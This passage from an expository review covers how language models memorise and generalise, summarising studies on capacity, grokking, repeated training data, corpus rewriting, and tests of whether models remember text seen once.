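
| Number of examples | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 11 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 50 examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the learner can pick one with small weights that adds little error on new inputs. With 100, only one set fits. It has to reproduce the noise in every target exactly, which usually takes large weights that produce large errors on new inputs. With 200, no set fits perfectly, so the learner can only fit the examples approximately, and much of the noise cancels out.

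As in linear regression, the peak for a language model occurs where the model has just enough capacity to fit all the training data. The peak also depends on training for long enough to fit a fixed dataset. One-pass training doesn't do this, so there is no reason to expect this kind of peak in an ordinary pretraining run.

### Does a full model have to generalise?

Morris and colleagues suggest that the second descent occurs because a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation. If they are right, pretraining on a huge corpus pushes a model towards general rules simply because the corpus exceeds the model's capacity.

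The measurements alone don't establish this. A fixed capacity guarantees that memorisation per example falls as examples are added, but it doesn't explain why total memorisation falls too. A model could keep its memory full of particular sequences, as it does with random strings, without learning the patterns.

Fewer exposures may explain part of the fall. Basareh and colleagues point out that with batch size and the number of updates fixed, each item appears in training less often as the dataset grows. A million updates on batches of 2,048 give each string about 200,000 exposures in a dataset of 10,000, but only about 200 in a dataset of 10 million. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a tenfold cut in exposures halved the amount stored.

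Each point on the curve is a separate model at the end of its training, plotted against the size of its dataset. The curve is easy to misread as the history of one model, because the abstract describes models that memorise until their capacity fills and then begin to generalise. The 2025 version called this change "grokking", which normally refers to a delay within a single training run, but the published abstract does not use the word.

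Some evidence supports the idea that models share information when space is short. Basareh and colleagues built datasets in which some facts followed from others. In one, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does. In another, a third of the facts came from combining two others, as "grandmother of" follows from "mother of" and "parent of". With 360 facts or more, the smallest transformer that could learn them all was smaller than the one needed for random facts, so the networks must have used the regularities to save space. But when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as in much earlier work, the structured datasets needed just as large a network as the random ones, so ordinary training may not find space-saving rules even when they exist.

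### Which knowledge gets the space

Gu and colleagues' knapsack theory, in which different kinds of knowledge compete for capacity, offers another reason for memorisation to fall. One bit spent on a fact saves one bit each time the fact comes up, so its value is the fact's frequency, f, in line with the value-of-memory formula. The rest of the capacity goes to patterns in web text, where the loss falls as a power law in capacity M,

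loss = C + A / M^α,

with constants C, A and α. The first patterns a model learns are worth a great deal and later ones less and less. One more bit spent on them saves αA / M^(1+α), so the model should store the fact only if

f > αA / M^(1+α).

A larger model has already learned the more valuable patterns, so rarer facts become worth storing. To test this, Gu and colleagues mixed 10,000 biographies into web text at widely varying frequencies, with biographies making up 1% of the mix. From the web loss, they estimated α at about 0.28, which predicts that the threshold frequency for storing a fact is inversely proportional to model size M to the power 1.28. The measured exponent was 1.15, so a model ten times as large can store facts about 14 times as rare. In three families of published models, larger models also reliably knew facts about less popular Wikipedia subjects, although the rate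 at which the required popularity fell with model size differed between families.

The threshold applies to an ideal learner, and in real training it appears as a steep rise in the time needed. As the biographies' share of the mix fell, the training needed to learn 40% of the facts at first grew in inverse proportion to the share, then much faster. At a share of 25%, it was more than twice the amount extrapolated from an exponential curve fitted to larger shares. Writing facts more briefly helps because each fact then appears more often in the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues added short records of name, birth date and occupation to a collection of real Wikipedia biographies, without raising the collection's share of the mix. When the records amounted to 30% of the original biographies' length, a 410-million-parameter model learned about 20 times as many facts as without them.

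The same reasoning would explain Morris and colleagues' falling curve. In a training set of n different sequences, a bit of storage that helps with only one sequence saves an average of 1/n of a bit per sequence, whereas a bit used for a common pattern helps with many sequences however large n becomes. As the dataset grows, more of the model's capacity therefore goes to patterns. This can happen before the model has filled up with examples, and the model may still not learn every rule in the data. Gu and colleagues' small models were trained on far more web text than they could store, yet they didn't learn to calculate slopes when the exercises were too rare.

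Real models can store less useful knowledge when they also train on worthless text, whereas an ideal learner would give that text no space and lose nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk", biographies of 100 million people who each appeared too rarely for the models to learn. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk. After 1,000 exposures, they still stored only about three-quarters as much as the models without junk had stored after 100. Junk about only 1,000 people, which the models saw repeatedly, did no harm.

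The models retained almost nothing about the 100 million people, so those biographies must have interfered with learning during training rather than displaced the useful ones in the finished model. Starting each useful biography with a special token reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold after 100 exposures. The harm therefore depends partly on whether the model can identify useful text in advance. In a one-pass corpus where many facts appear only once, similar interference could slow the learning of facts that recur.

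### A race between memorising and generalising

If models generalised only because they lacked room to memorise, models with plenty of room should memorise first. Song and Ye tested this on modular division, which, like modular addition, has a complete table of answers and an exact rule. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the table for each of ten primes between 97 and 139. For the prime 113, that half contains 6,328 answers. Memorising them takes about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter.

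For several primes, the smallest transformers that got nearly all the answers right on both halves of the table were slightly smaller than this estimate. They apparently had too little room to store the training answers and learned a more compact solution, as one would expect from Morris and colleagues' explanation. But transformers well above the estimate, which had room for the table, also generalised straight away. Only considerably larger ones fitted the training half first and generalised later.

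Song and Ye therefore compared two speeds. They timed how long a transformer of each size took to generalise on modular division, and how long it took to memorise random data with the same amount of information. Memorising time depended mainly on f, which here is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

time to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f) epochs.

A model takes about 37 epochs to memorise data that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise data that fill half of it. The same data fill a smaller fraction of a larger model's capacity, so the larger model memorises them faster. It also generalises faster, but the speed-up is smaller. Small models finish generalising before they could have memorised the answers, but large models memorise them first.

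Across the ten primes, the model size at which the two speeds matched correlated almost perfectly with the size at which consistent grokking began, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller. Song and Ye also fitted curves to both speeds, and these predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently above a prime of about 168. This was roughly right. Although they found consistent grokking in five cases at the primes 173, 181 and 191, they found it in none of the models they tried at 193, 197 or 199.

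The comparison has some weaknesses. The random data had random inputs as well as random answers, so they may be harder or easier to fit than a division table for reasons other than their size. The time to generalise also includes any time spent memorising along the way. Even so, models with spare capacity were directly observed to generalise early, and a shortage of space can't explain that.

### Generalising first, memorising later

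In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) followed individual models through training to see whether generalisation or memorisation came first. Their first artificial language had 250 tokens in five categories of 50. A token from category M was always followed by one from N, and a token from P by one from Q. Each pair occurred once in the whole dataset, so the test pairs did not appear in training, although their individual tokens did.

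The models learned the rule early. The largest of the three had organised its token representations around the categories within 300 updates, and the middle one had learned the rule almost perfectly by about 1,000. With 8,000 training sequences in batches of 64, those points correspond to about two and eight passes over the data. Training continued for 500,000 updates, or 4,000 passes, and the rule then weakened in these two models. To examine this, Wang and colleagues created artificial tokens whose representations lay between those of real M and P tokens. Early in training, the models classified them as M-like or P-like according to which group was closer. By the end, the largest model no longer gave the right category much probability, even at the exact centre of a group.

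The second experiment made the comparison in bits, using strings built from sixty tokens in six categories of ten. Each string had one token from each category, in one of two orders. Guessing uniformly among the tokens would take 35.4 bits per string, and perfect knowledge of the grammar would reduce that to 20.9. A model that needs fewer than 20.9 bits for its training strings must have learned which strings it was trained on. At first, the bits needed for training strings and new strings fell together towards 20.9 in all three models. Later, the smallest model stayed close to that level, while the two larger ones went below it on training strings and got worse on new ones. These changes were by far the greatest in the largest model.

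Learning the grammar lowers the loss by 14.5 bits per string. The training set contained half of the 100,000 possible combinations of the five core categories, so memorising which half lowers the loss by only one more bit. Since the grammar lowers the loss much more and takes far less space to store, it makes sense that the model learns it first.

Capacity still seems to determine what happens later. Recording which 50,000 of the 100,000 combinations were in the training set takes about 100,000 bits. Judging by their layers and widths, the three models had roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could hold about 7,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits. The smallest model had far too little capacity and hardly memorised. The middle one had about enough and memorised moderately, and the largest had plenty and memorised heavily. This agrees with Morris and colleagues'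 finding that models memorise little when the data far exceed their capacity, although none of these three models had to fill its capacity before it generalised.

Wang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that memorising comes first. The results are convincing for these languages, but they don't show that generalising always comes first. The categories were easy to learn from how tokens combined, whereas a network takes much longer to find the rule for modular arithmetic, and in grokking runs it often memorises the table first. Both orders are consistent with the idea that whichever is faster to learn comes first. The models also trained without weight decay, one of the pressures that favour a compact rule over a table. Their later memorisation relied on repetition. In the second experiment, a million updates amounted to 128 passes over the training strings, and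 each core combination came up 20 times in every pass.

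## What does repetition do to language models?

Researchers usually compare ways of training a language model using a fixed amount of computation. For a model of a given size, this also fixes the number of training tokens, so every repeated token takes the place of a fresh one. How much this harms the model depends heavily on how the repeats are spread. Going through a whole corpus four times can be almost as good as training on four times as much fresh text, but repeating a thousandth of the training data 100 times can do as much harm as halving the size of the model.

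### A small pool repeated many times

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens appeared once and the other 10% came from a small pool of repeated text. The researchers kept that share fixed and varied the size of the pool, which changed the number of repeats.

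Repeating a large pool of data a few times did little damage, and neither did repeating a tiny pool very many times. Pools between these extremes did the most. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst pool was about 0.1% of the training tokens, repeated 100 times, which raised the model's test loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters.

Some rough arithmetic shows how a tenth of the data could do this. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a model half its size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises the pool, so that its loss there is zero, but predicts all other text only as well as the smaller one. Its average training loss is then

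0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98 nats,

slightly better than before. Training therefore favours the exchange, although the model now predicts all new text worse. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the worst case occurs when the pool is small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. In support of this, the damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

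Repetition particularly harmed copying, a general procedure that works whatever the text says. The researchers measured copying by the loss on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. With only 3% of tokens repeated at the most damaging rate, some models copied as badly as normal models a third of their size, although their ordinary test loss was no worse than that of a model about 15% smaller. Their induction heads, which continue repeated strings, were also weaker. The effect was clear in a one-layer model, which is too shallow for induction heads but can copy in a simpler way. When "Pot" appeared after several mentions of the Potters, a model trained without repeats gave "ters" a probability above 97%, while one trained with repeats gave it less than 4%.

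It is less clear how the damage happens inside the network. In one two-layer model, a simpler kind of head seemed to have replaced the induction head, but the researchers could not trace the copying errors to particular heads.

### The damage in units of compute

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the small models had far more text per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) scaled the training data with the model. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web pages. They used 20 tokens per parameter as the standard amount, and also trained most sizes on between a quarter and four times as much. As in the earlier study, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated pool, with from one to 20,000 copies of each document shuffled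 into the rest.

In each series of runs, the loss peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, at 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. The peaks were often broad, and in some series the loss fell only slightly at very high repeat counts. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, and the largest with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens.

A loss increase of a few per cent sounds minor, so Chudnovsky and colleagues converted it into compute. They fitted a curve to the six models trained on the standard budget without repetition:

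loss = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317) nats,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For any model trained with repeats, this curve gives the compute that would have produced the same loss without them. The compute-equivalent loss is the share of the actual compute that this leaves over.

The largest model used about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.93 nats. With the worst pool, the loss was about 3.01 nats, which the curve reaches with only 67% of the compute, so the repetition was equivalent to losing 33% of the compute. More compute reduces only the part of the loss above 2.365 nats, and does so slowly, so a difference of 0.08 nats corresponds to a large difference in compute. The repeated tokens used only 10% of the compute, so training on them did more harm than leaving them out would have done.

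For the smallest models, the worst compute-equivalent loss was 19%. These percentages are less certain than the existence of the peak, because the curve has three fitted parameters and only six data points, and each setting was run only once.

### The same peak in linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads and doesn't need gradient descent. Each label is a weighted sum of many random inputs, but the model is given only some of them. In any finite sample, the hidden inputs correlate slightly with the visible ones by chance, and the model fits these correlations as if they were real effects. This noise partly cancels across different examples, but it is identical in every copy of one example, so repetition amplifies it.

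If the hidden inputs alone would cause an error of 1, the expected test error is

1 + tr[(U + rD)⁻¹ (U + r²D) (U + rD)⁻¹].

Here r is the number of copies, U and D are matrices that summarise the visible inputs of the unrepeated and repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Repetition is a problem because the accidents add up in proportion to r², whereas with r independent examples they would add up only in proportion to r.

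Suppose the learner sees 100 inputs and trains on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 come from the repeated pool. The formula then gives roughly these results:

| Copies of each pool example | Different examples in the pool | Error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.9% |

When each repeated example has only a few copies, its chance features gain little extra influence. When a single example has all the copies, its chance features gain a lot of influence but distort only one of the 100 directions in which the learner's weights can vary. Ten examples with 100 copies each still have a large influence, and they distort more directions.

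This mechanism may be a better explanation because it doesn't require the model to run short of space. At the worst point, the largest language model's pool contained about 19 million bits, if each token carried the model's usual 4.2 bits of surprise. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, the model would have room for 1.2 billion bits. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the capacity for facts seen 100 times, the pool would fill only about 6% of the model. A shortage of storage is therefore unlikely to account for all the damage. However, the regression model is only an analogy, and nobody has shown that the same accidents cause the peak in transformers.

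### How far the peak extrapolates

In the models that Chudnovsky and colleagues tested, the most damaging number of repeats roughly halved each time model size doubled. Extended further, their fitted line reaches one appearance per document at about 60 billion parameters. A single appearance is not repetition, so the pattern must change before models reach that size. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated from their own results that showing data just twice would seriously harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but only if those models trained on 100 billion tokens, far less than developers would use.

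In Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit, the worst pool grows as compute to the power 0.93, slightly slower than compute itself, although they describe it as growing faster. The pool grows faster than the training set, so larger models are most at risk when a larger share of the corpus is repeated fewer times. It is unknown whether they would lose more than a third of their compute.

### Repeating the whole corpus

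Repetition appears to do much less harm when every document repeats equally often. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. After four passes over 44 billion tokens, that model had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size after one pass over 178 billion.

They summarised the value of repetition as an effective amount of fresh data. For a corpus of U tokens and R passes after the first, it is

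U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))].

By this formula, four passes over the corpus are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. No number of passes can be equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

Extra passes can hurt, although the formula implies that they never do. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well one could train a model on just 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With standard settings, too many passes made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

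Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. Training several models separately on the same text and averaging their outputs improved the results further. The standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to match the loss of the best combination, extrapolated to unlimited compute. A small corpus evidently contains far more information useful for predicting new text than a model extracts in one pass.

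Averaged models did best when each was trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than is best for a single model. Each model was more overfitted, but averaging presumably cancelled some of their separate errors. Kim and colleagues then trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight averaged models, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

### How many passes are too many?

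Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat repetition as having two separate effects. Repeated tokens lower the loss as fresh ones would, but they also add a penalty for overfitting. In the simplest version, the penalty is

P × R × N / U,

where R is again the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and P a fitted constant. Doubling the model or halving the corpus doubles the penalty.

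They tested this by using the fuller version of their formula to choose a model size and number of passes. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, it gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. A standard formula that treats repeats as fresh text gave 700 million parameters and ten passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.73, compared with 20.44 for the smaller one. Raising weight decay to ten times the usual strength cut P by about 70%. In modular addition, weight decay likewise made networks favour the rule over the lookup table.

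Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found nearly the same relationship in models trained without weight decay. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how the text divides into tokens. Compared with fresh data and the same compute, repetition raised the loss by about

0.02 × (R × N / U)^1.07 bits per byte.

For a model with 300 million parameters and a training budget of 6 billion tokens, making four passes over 1.5 billion tokens raises its loss by only about 0.01 bits per byte compared with training on 6 billion tokens without repetition. Making sixteen passes over 375 million tokens raises it by about 0.29.

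Researchers have disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition, partly because the answer depends on whether the corpus grows with the model. On a fixed corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, about four passes were best at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

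The order of the repeats also mattered. Chai and Xiong split a corpus into blocks and showed each block several times in a row before moving to the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with the same number of full passes over the corpus. It also almost closed the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text. The model did badly on both, so the small gap does not indicate that it memorised little, as a small gap usually would.

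Repetition does less harm with some kinds of text than with others. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematical text can largely replace additional unique text, whereas repeated Wikipedia text can't beyond about two passes. This may be because mathematical texts share methods, while encyclopaedia articles mostly contain separate facts. But code also relies on shared rules, and in Chai and Xiong's experiments repeating it did more harm than repeating ordinary prose, which they link to code's more predictable mix of tokens.

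### One wording or many

Exact copies repeat the wording of a text along with its content. Allen-Zhu and Li separated the two with biographies of 100,000 invented people. They trained models on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

When each person had one fixed biography, the models could recite almost everything but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A larger model also failed, even after 1,350 passes. New wording alone raised accuracy from 9.7% to 41%, and showing the same sentences in five different orders raised it to 70%. When each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order, accuracy was 96.6%.

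To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to read each fact from the network's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the network had trained on one version of each biography, they could hardly read a person's employer until the word just before it. The network had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding text, including the birth date and university, instead of linking it to the name. When the network had trained on five shuffled versions, they could read all the facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. A question gives only the name, so the network can answer it only if it has linked the fact to the name. This link resembles the coupling that Feldman's theorem requires.

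Besides varied wording, adding questions to the original training also worked. When it included questions about half the people, models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the rest, even with only one biography per person. Including varied biographies of only some people also helped the models answer questions about the others.

### Rewriting a corpus

These results suggest that developers short of text should rewrite it rather than repeat it, but experiments on ordinary text have had mixed results. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to rewrite web documents as questions, tables and other formats. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, rewriting had the higher potential for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition had the higher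 potential above about 190 million. They extended their fitted formula to larger models and predict that rewriting becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters or more, over ten times the size of any model they trained.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports the opposite trend with model size. On tasks that required drawing inferences from a passage, exact repeats improved performance up to about 20 exposures, after which it fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving up to about 40 exposures in models with at least 7 billion parameters, but paraphrasing was slightly harmful at 1 billion. Larger training batches, which mix in more general text at each step, also prevented the sharp decline, and at a batch size of 256, exact repeats did nearly as well as paraphrases. For recalling facts, larger batches hardly helped exact repeats, while paraphrasing did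 help the larger models.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why their results conflict. Qin and colleagues looked mainly at the average loss on web documents, to which any one fact contributes very little. The other study tested knowledge from particular passages, where a memory tied to one wording is a serious disadvantage.

The quality of the rewriting may also matter. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that a rewriting model with 1 billion parameters was too weak to produce useful text, and that stronger models gained more from training on good rewrites. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that using a rewriting model larger than 1 billion parameters brought little benefit for most instructions. What the instructions asked for mattered more, and structured teaching formats worked better than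 plain paraphrase. Models still needed original web text for common sense and variety of language.

A model that rewrites a corpus has trained on other text, so its output may contain information that the corpus lacks. Comparisons on web text therefore isolate the effect of wording less cleanly than the invented biographies do.

### Why repetition helps with arithmetic but harms pretraining

Charton and Kempe's networks learned arithmetic from repeated examples but not from fresh ones, given the same compute. In language model pretraining, however, fresh text gave a lower loss than repeated text in nearly every equal-compute comparison.

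| Study | What repeated | Times seen | Result compared with fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charton and Kempe | 50 million multiplication problems | 12 | Accuracy of 60% instead of 3% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | A whole text corpus | 4 | Loss 0.5% higher |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | A pool of web pages, 10% of training | 155 | Loss equal to training with 67% of the compute |

The number of repeats can't explain the difference. In two-set training, mixing fresh problems with a small set repeated about 3,000 times still helped. Chudnovsky and colleagues mixed web pages in much the same way, and this harmed models of every size.

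The effect of repetition depends on what the repeated examples have in common with the test. All the problems in an arithmetic task follow one rule, so if repeating a small set helps a network find that rule, it will help with every new problem. Web pages also share patterns such as grammar, but a model has usually learned most of what it can from these after a few passes. Further passes mainly teach it the details of each page, which rarely help it predict another.

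The two kinds of training also differ in how well fresh data works. Networks trained on fresh multiplication problems were stuck, and repetition could get them learning. A language model's loss falls steadily on fresh text, so it doesn't need repetition to start learning, and only the drawbacks of repetition remain.

Repetition could still have a benefit that average loss doesn't show, because learning a rule that rarely applies barely lowers the loss. None of these pretraining experiments tested for such a rule. In the closest test, Hernandez and colleagues measured copying, a general procedure, and found that repetition harmed it more than it harmed average loss. But small transformers easily learn to copy from fresh strings, so copying isn't the kind of rule we should expect repetition to help with.

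## Do language models remember text they saw once?

The worst case for Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model was a pool of web pages that each appeared about 155 times, but most documents in a pretraining corpus appear only once or a few times, at least in the same wording. A single exposure leaves a trace that a sensitive test can sometimes find at the end of training, but the model can rarely reproduce the text. Many apparent exceptions involve text that also occurs in other versions, or that a good model can predict without having seen it.

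### Three tests of memory

A completion test gives a model the opening of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) required the model to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly, choosing its most probable token at each step. If a passage is long and hard to predict, reproducing it is strong evidence that the model remembers it. A failed test is only weak evidence that the model doesn't remember the text, because some memorised text appears only with a longer prompt. In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the passages correctly with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

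The test also treats a single wrong token as a complete failure. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) couldn't reproduce 10–20% of the completions that other researchers had recorded for the same models, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

A membership test is meant to distinguish training texts from unseen ones, usually by their loss. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Loss alone is a crude guide because some texts are much harder to predict than others. A licence notice that the model has never seen may have a lower loss than a poem it trained on. The unseen texts must also be the same kind as the training texts. Some earlier studies used newer articles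 as their unseen texts, so a test could succeed just by detecting how recent a text was.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, corrected for difficulty with 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the documents. About half of the reference models had trained on any given text, so the researchers could see how training on that text usually changed its loss. They could then check whether the tested model more closely resembled the models that had trained on the text or those that had not. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for one epoch, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70.

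This test can detect traces that are far too weak for the model to reproduce the text. For one model, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training texts. Of these, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. But even for the text that was easiest to reproduce, the model would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing a correct copy.

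The most direct test, for counterfactual memorisation, compares models trained with and without a particular text. It requires extra training, and it can miss memorisation if near-copies of the text remain in the corpus, as with the flight advertisements.

### Correct completions without memory

Carlini and colleagues also gave their passages to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text, to see how many were merely predictable. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while a model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

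In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each document, they checked whether the model could produce the second 25 tokens from the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of the 50-token passages that the model had completed from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

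Exact deletion had left many near-duplicates in the data. Liu and colleagues checked a random selection of the passages the model could still complete and found near-duplicates of every one. They then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a completed passage. After this, the model could still complete about 1% of the passages. These were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, whereas the passages it could complete after exact deletion had included famous quotations. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment with 1,000 passages and another model, OLMo-2-1B, and also found that the model could complete a significant share of passages it had never seen.

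A model can even reconstruct a text from damaged copies. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many versions of a recent text, each with some tokens replaced by random ones. With half the tokens replaced, a model with only 500 million parameters still learned to reproduce the original. No version contained a long correct passage, but the errors fell in different places, so the versions together contained the whole text. A search for long exact matches would have found no copy of the text in the training data.

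In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) looked at apparent cases of memorisation after one exposure. They sampled 5,000 sequences from the training data of Pythia models. Of the sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model could complete, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. The researchers read through the remaining 6% and sorted them by hand:

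| Kind of text | Share of rare completions |
|---|---|
| Templates, with the variable details usually given in the prompt | 54% |
| Variants of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Patterns that continue predictably, such as numbered lists | 17% |
| Combinations of common patterns, with the prompt showing how they combine | 8% |

In each case, either the exact search had undercounted how often the text appeared or the model hadn't memorised it. Some versions of the model saved before the text came up in training could already complete it. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorising a text word for word after one exposure is probably an illusion.

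### How memory grows with the number of copies

Carlini and colleagues studied the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile and have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. Each doubling of the number of copies of a passage in the training data added about the same number of percentage points to the share of passages the models could complete. The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies. Given a prompt of 150 tokens, a model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 54% of passages with 100 copies. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share completed.

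The number of copies of a passage doesn't perfectly predict how well a model can complete it, because some passages are easier to complete than others. T5 models, which are trained to fill in missing words, completed passages with about 140 copies more easily than passages with about 180. Most of the passages with about 140 copies consisted mainly of blank space.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4 with and without duplicates. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained on the original data completed 3.6%, and the one trained after exact deduplication completed 1.2%. We can't take 1.2% as the rate for text seen once, because it includes predictable passages and passages with surviving near-duplicates. Deduplication didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies in the original data, which Carlini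 and colleagues attribute to copies that the filter missed.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled the number of copies by inserting texts into the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. They added book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts to some of these corpora, choosing at random how many copies of each to use, from none to 256. They first removed documents that matched the inserted texts. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not harm the models' general abilities.

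For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, a membership test based on loss alone gave these AUC scores:

| Copies inserted | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best of the four membership tests scored only 0.58 for texts with one copy. None of these tests used reference models, so a stronger test might have detected more. It took more copies to show an effect in completion tests than in loss. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss was measurably lower after four copies, but exact completions became more common only after 16.

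In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question and its answer still raised accuracy on three standard tests. In two of them, the model picks whichever answer has the lowest loss, so a tiny drop in loss can change the result when two answers are close. With small exceptions, training on some questions from a test didn't improve accuracy on the rest. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it lowered accuracy on unseen questions.

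With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens remembered less than those trained on 100 billion in nearly every test. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. Each inserted text makes up a fifth as much of the larger corpus, so by the value-of-memory formula, remembering it is worth a fifth as much for prediction. The larger corpus also puts five times as much other text between copies, giving the model more time to forget.

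### Following one text through training

To follow a single text, we can start with the update in which the model trains on it. In plain gradient descent with learning rate ε and a batch of B texts, the loss on text i changes by about

−(ε/B) × (‖gᵢ‖² + the sum of gᵢ·gⱼ over the other texts j in the batch),

where g is a text's gradient. The first term is the text's effect on its own loss. The rest comes from what it has in common with the other texts in the batch, and would lower its loss even if the model had never trained on it. With 1,024 texts in a batch, as in Pythia's pretraining, a text's effect on itself is about a thousandth of what it would be if the model trained on that text alone at the same learning rate.

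Huang and colleagues tested this by continuing to train Pythia models with a new text in the first batch. They then prompted the models with excerpts from many points in the text and recorded the longest continuation they got right. With batches of 128, the 6.9-billion-parameter model correctly continued the text for at most about 12 tokens, and larger batches shortened this considerably. Recall peaked 25 to 100 updates after the model saw the text, probably because the optimiser carries part of each gradient over into later updates.

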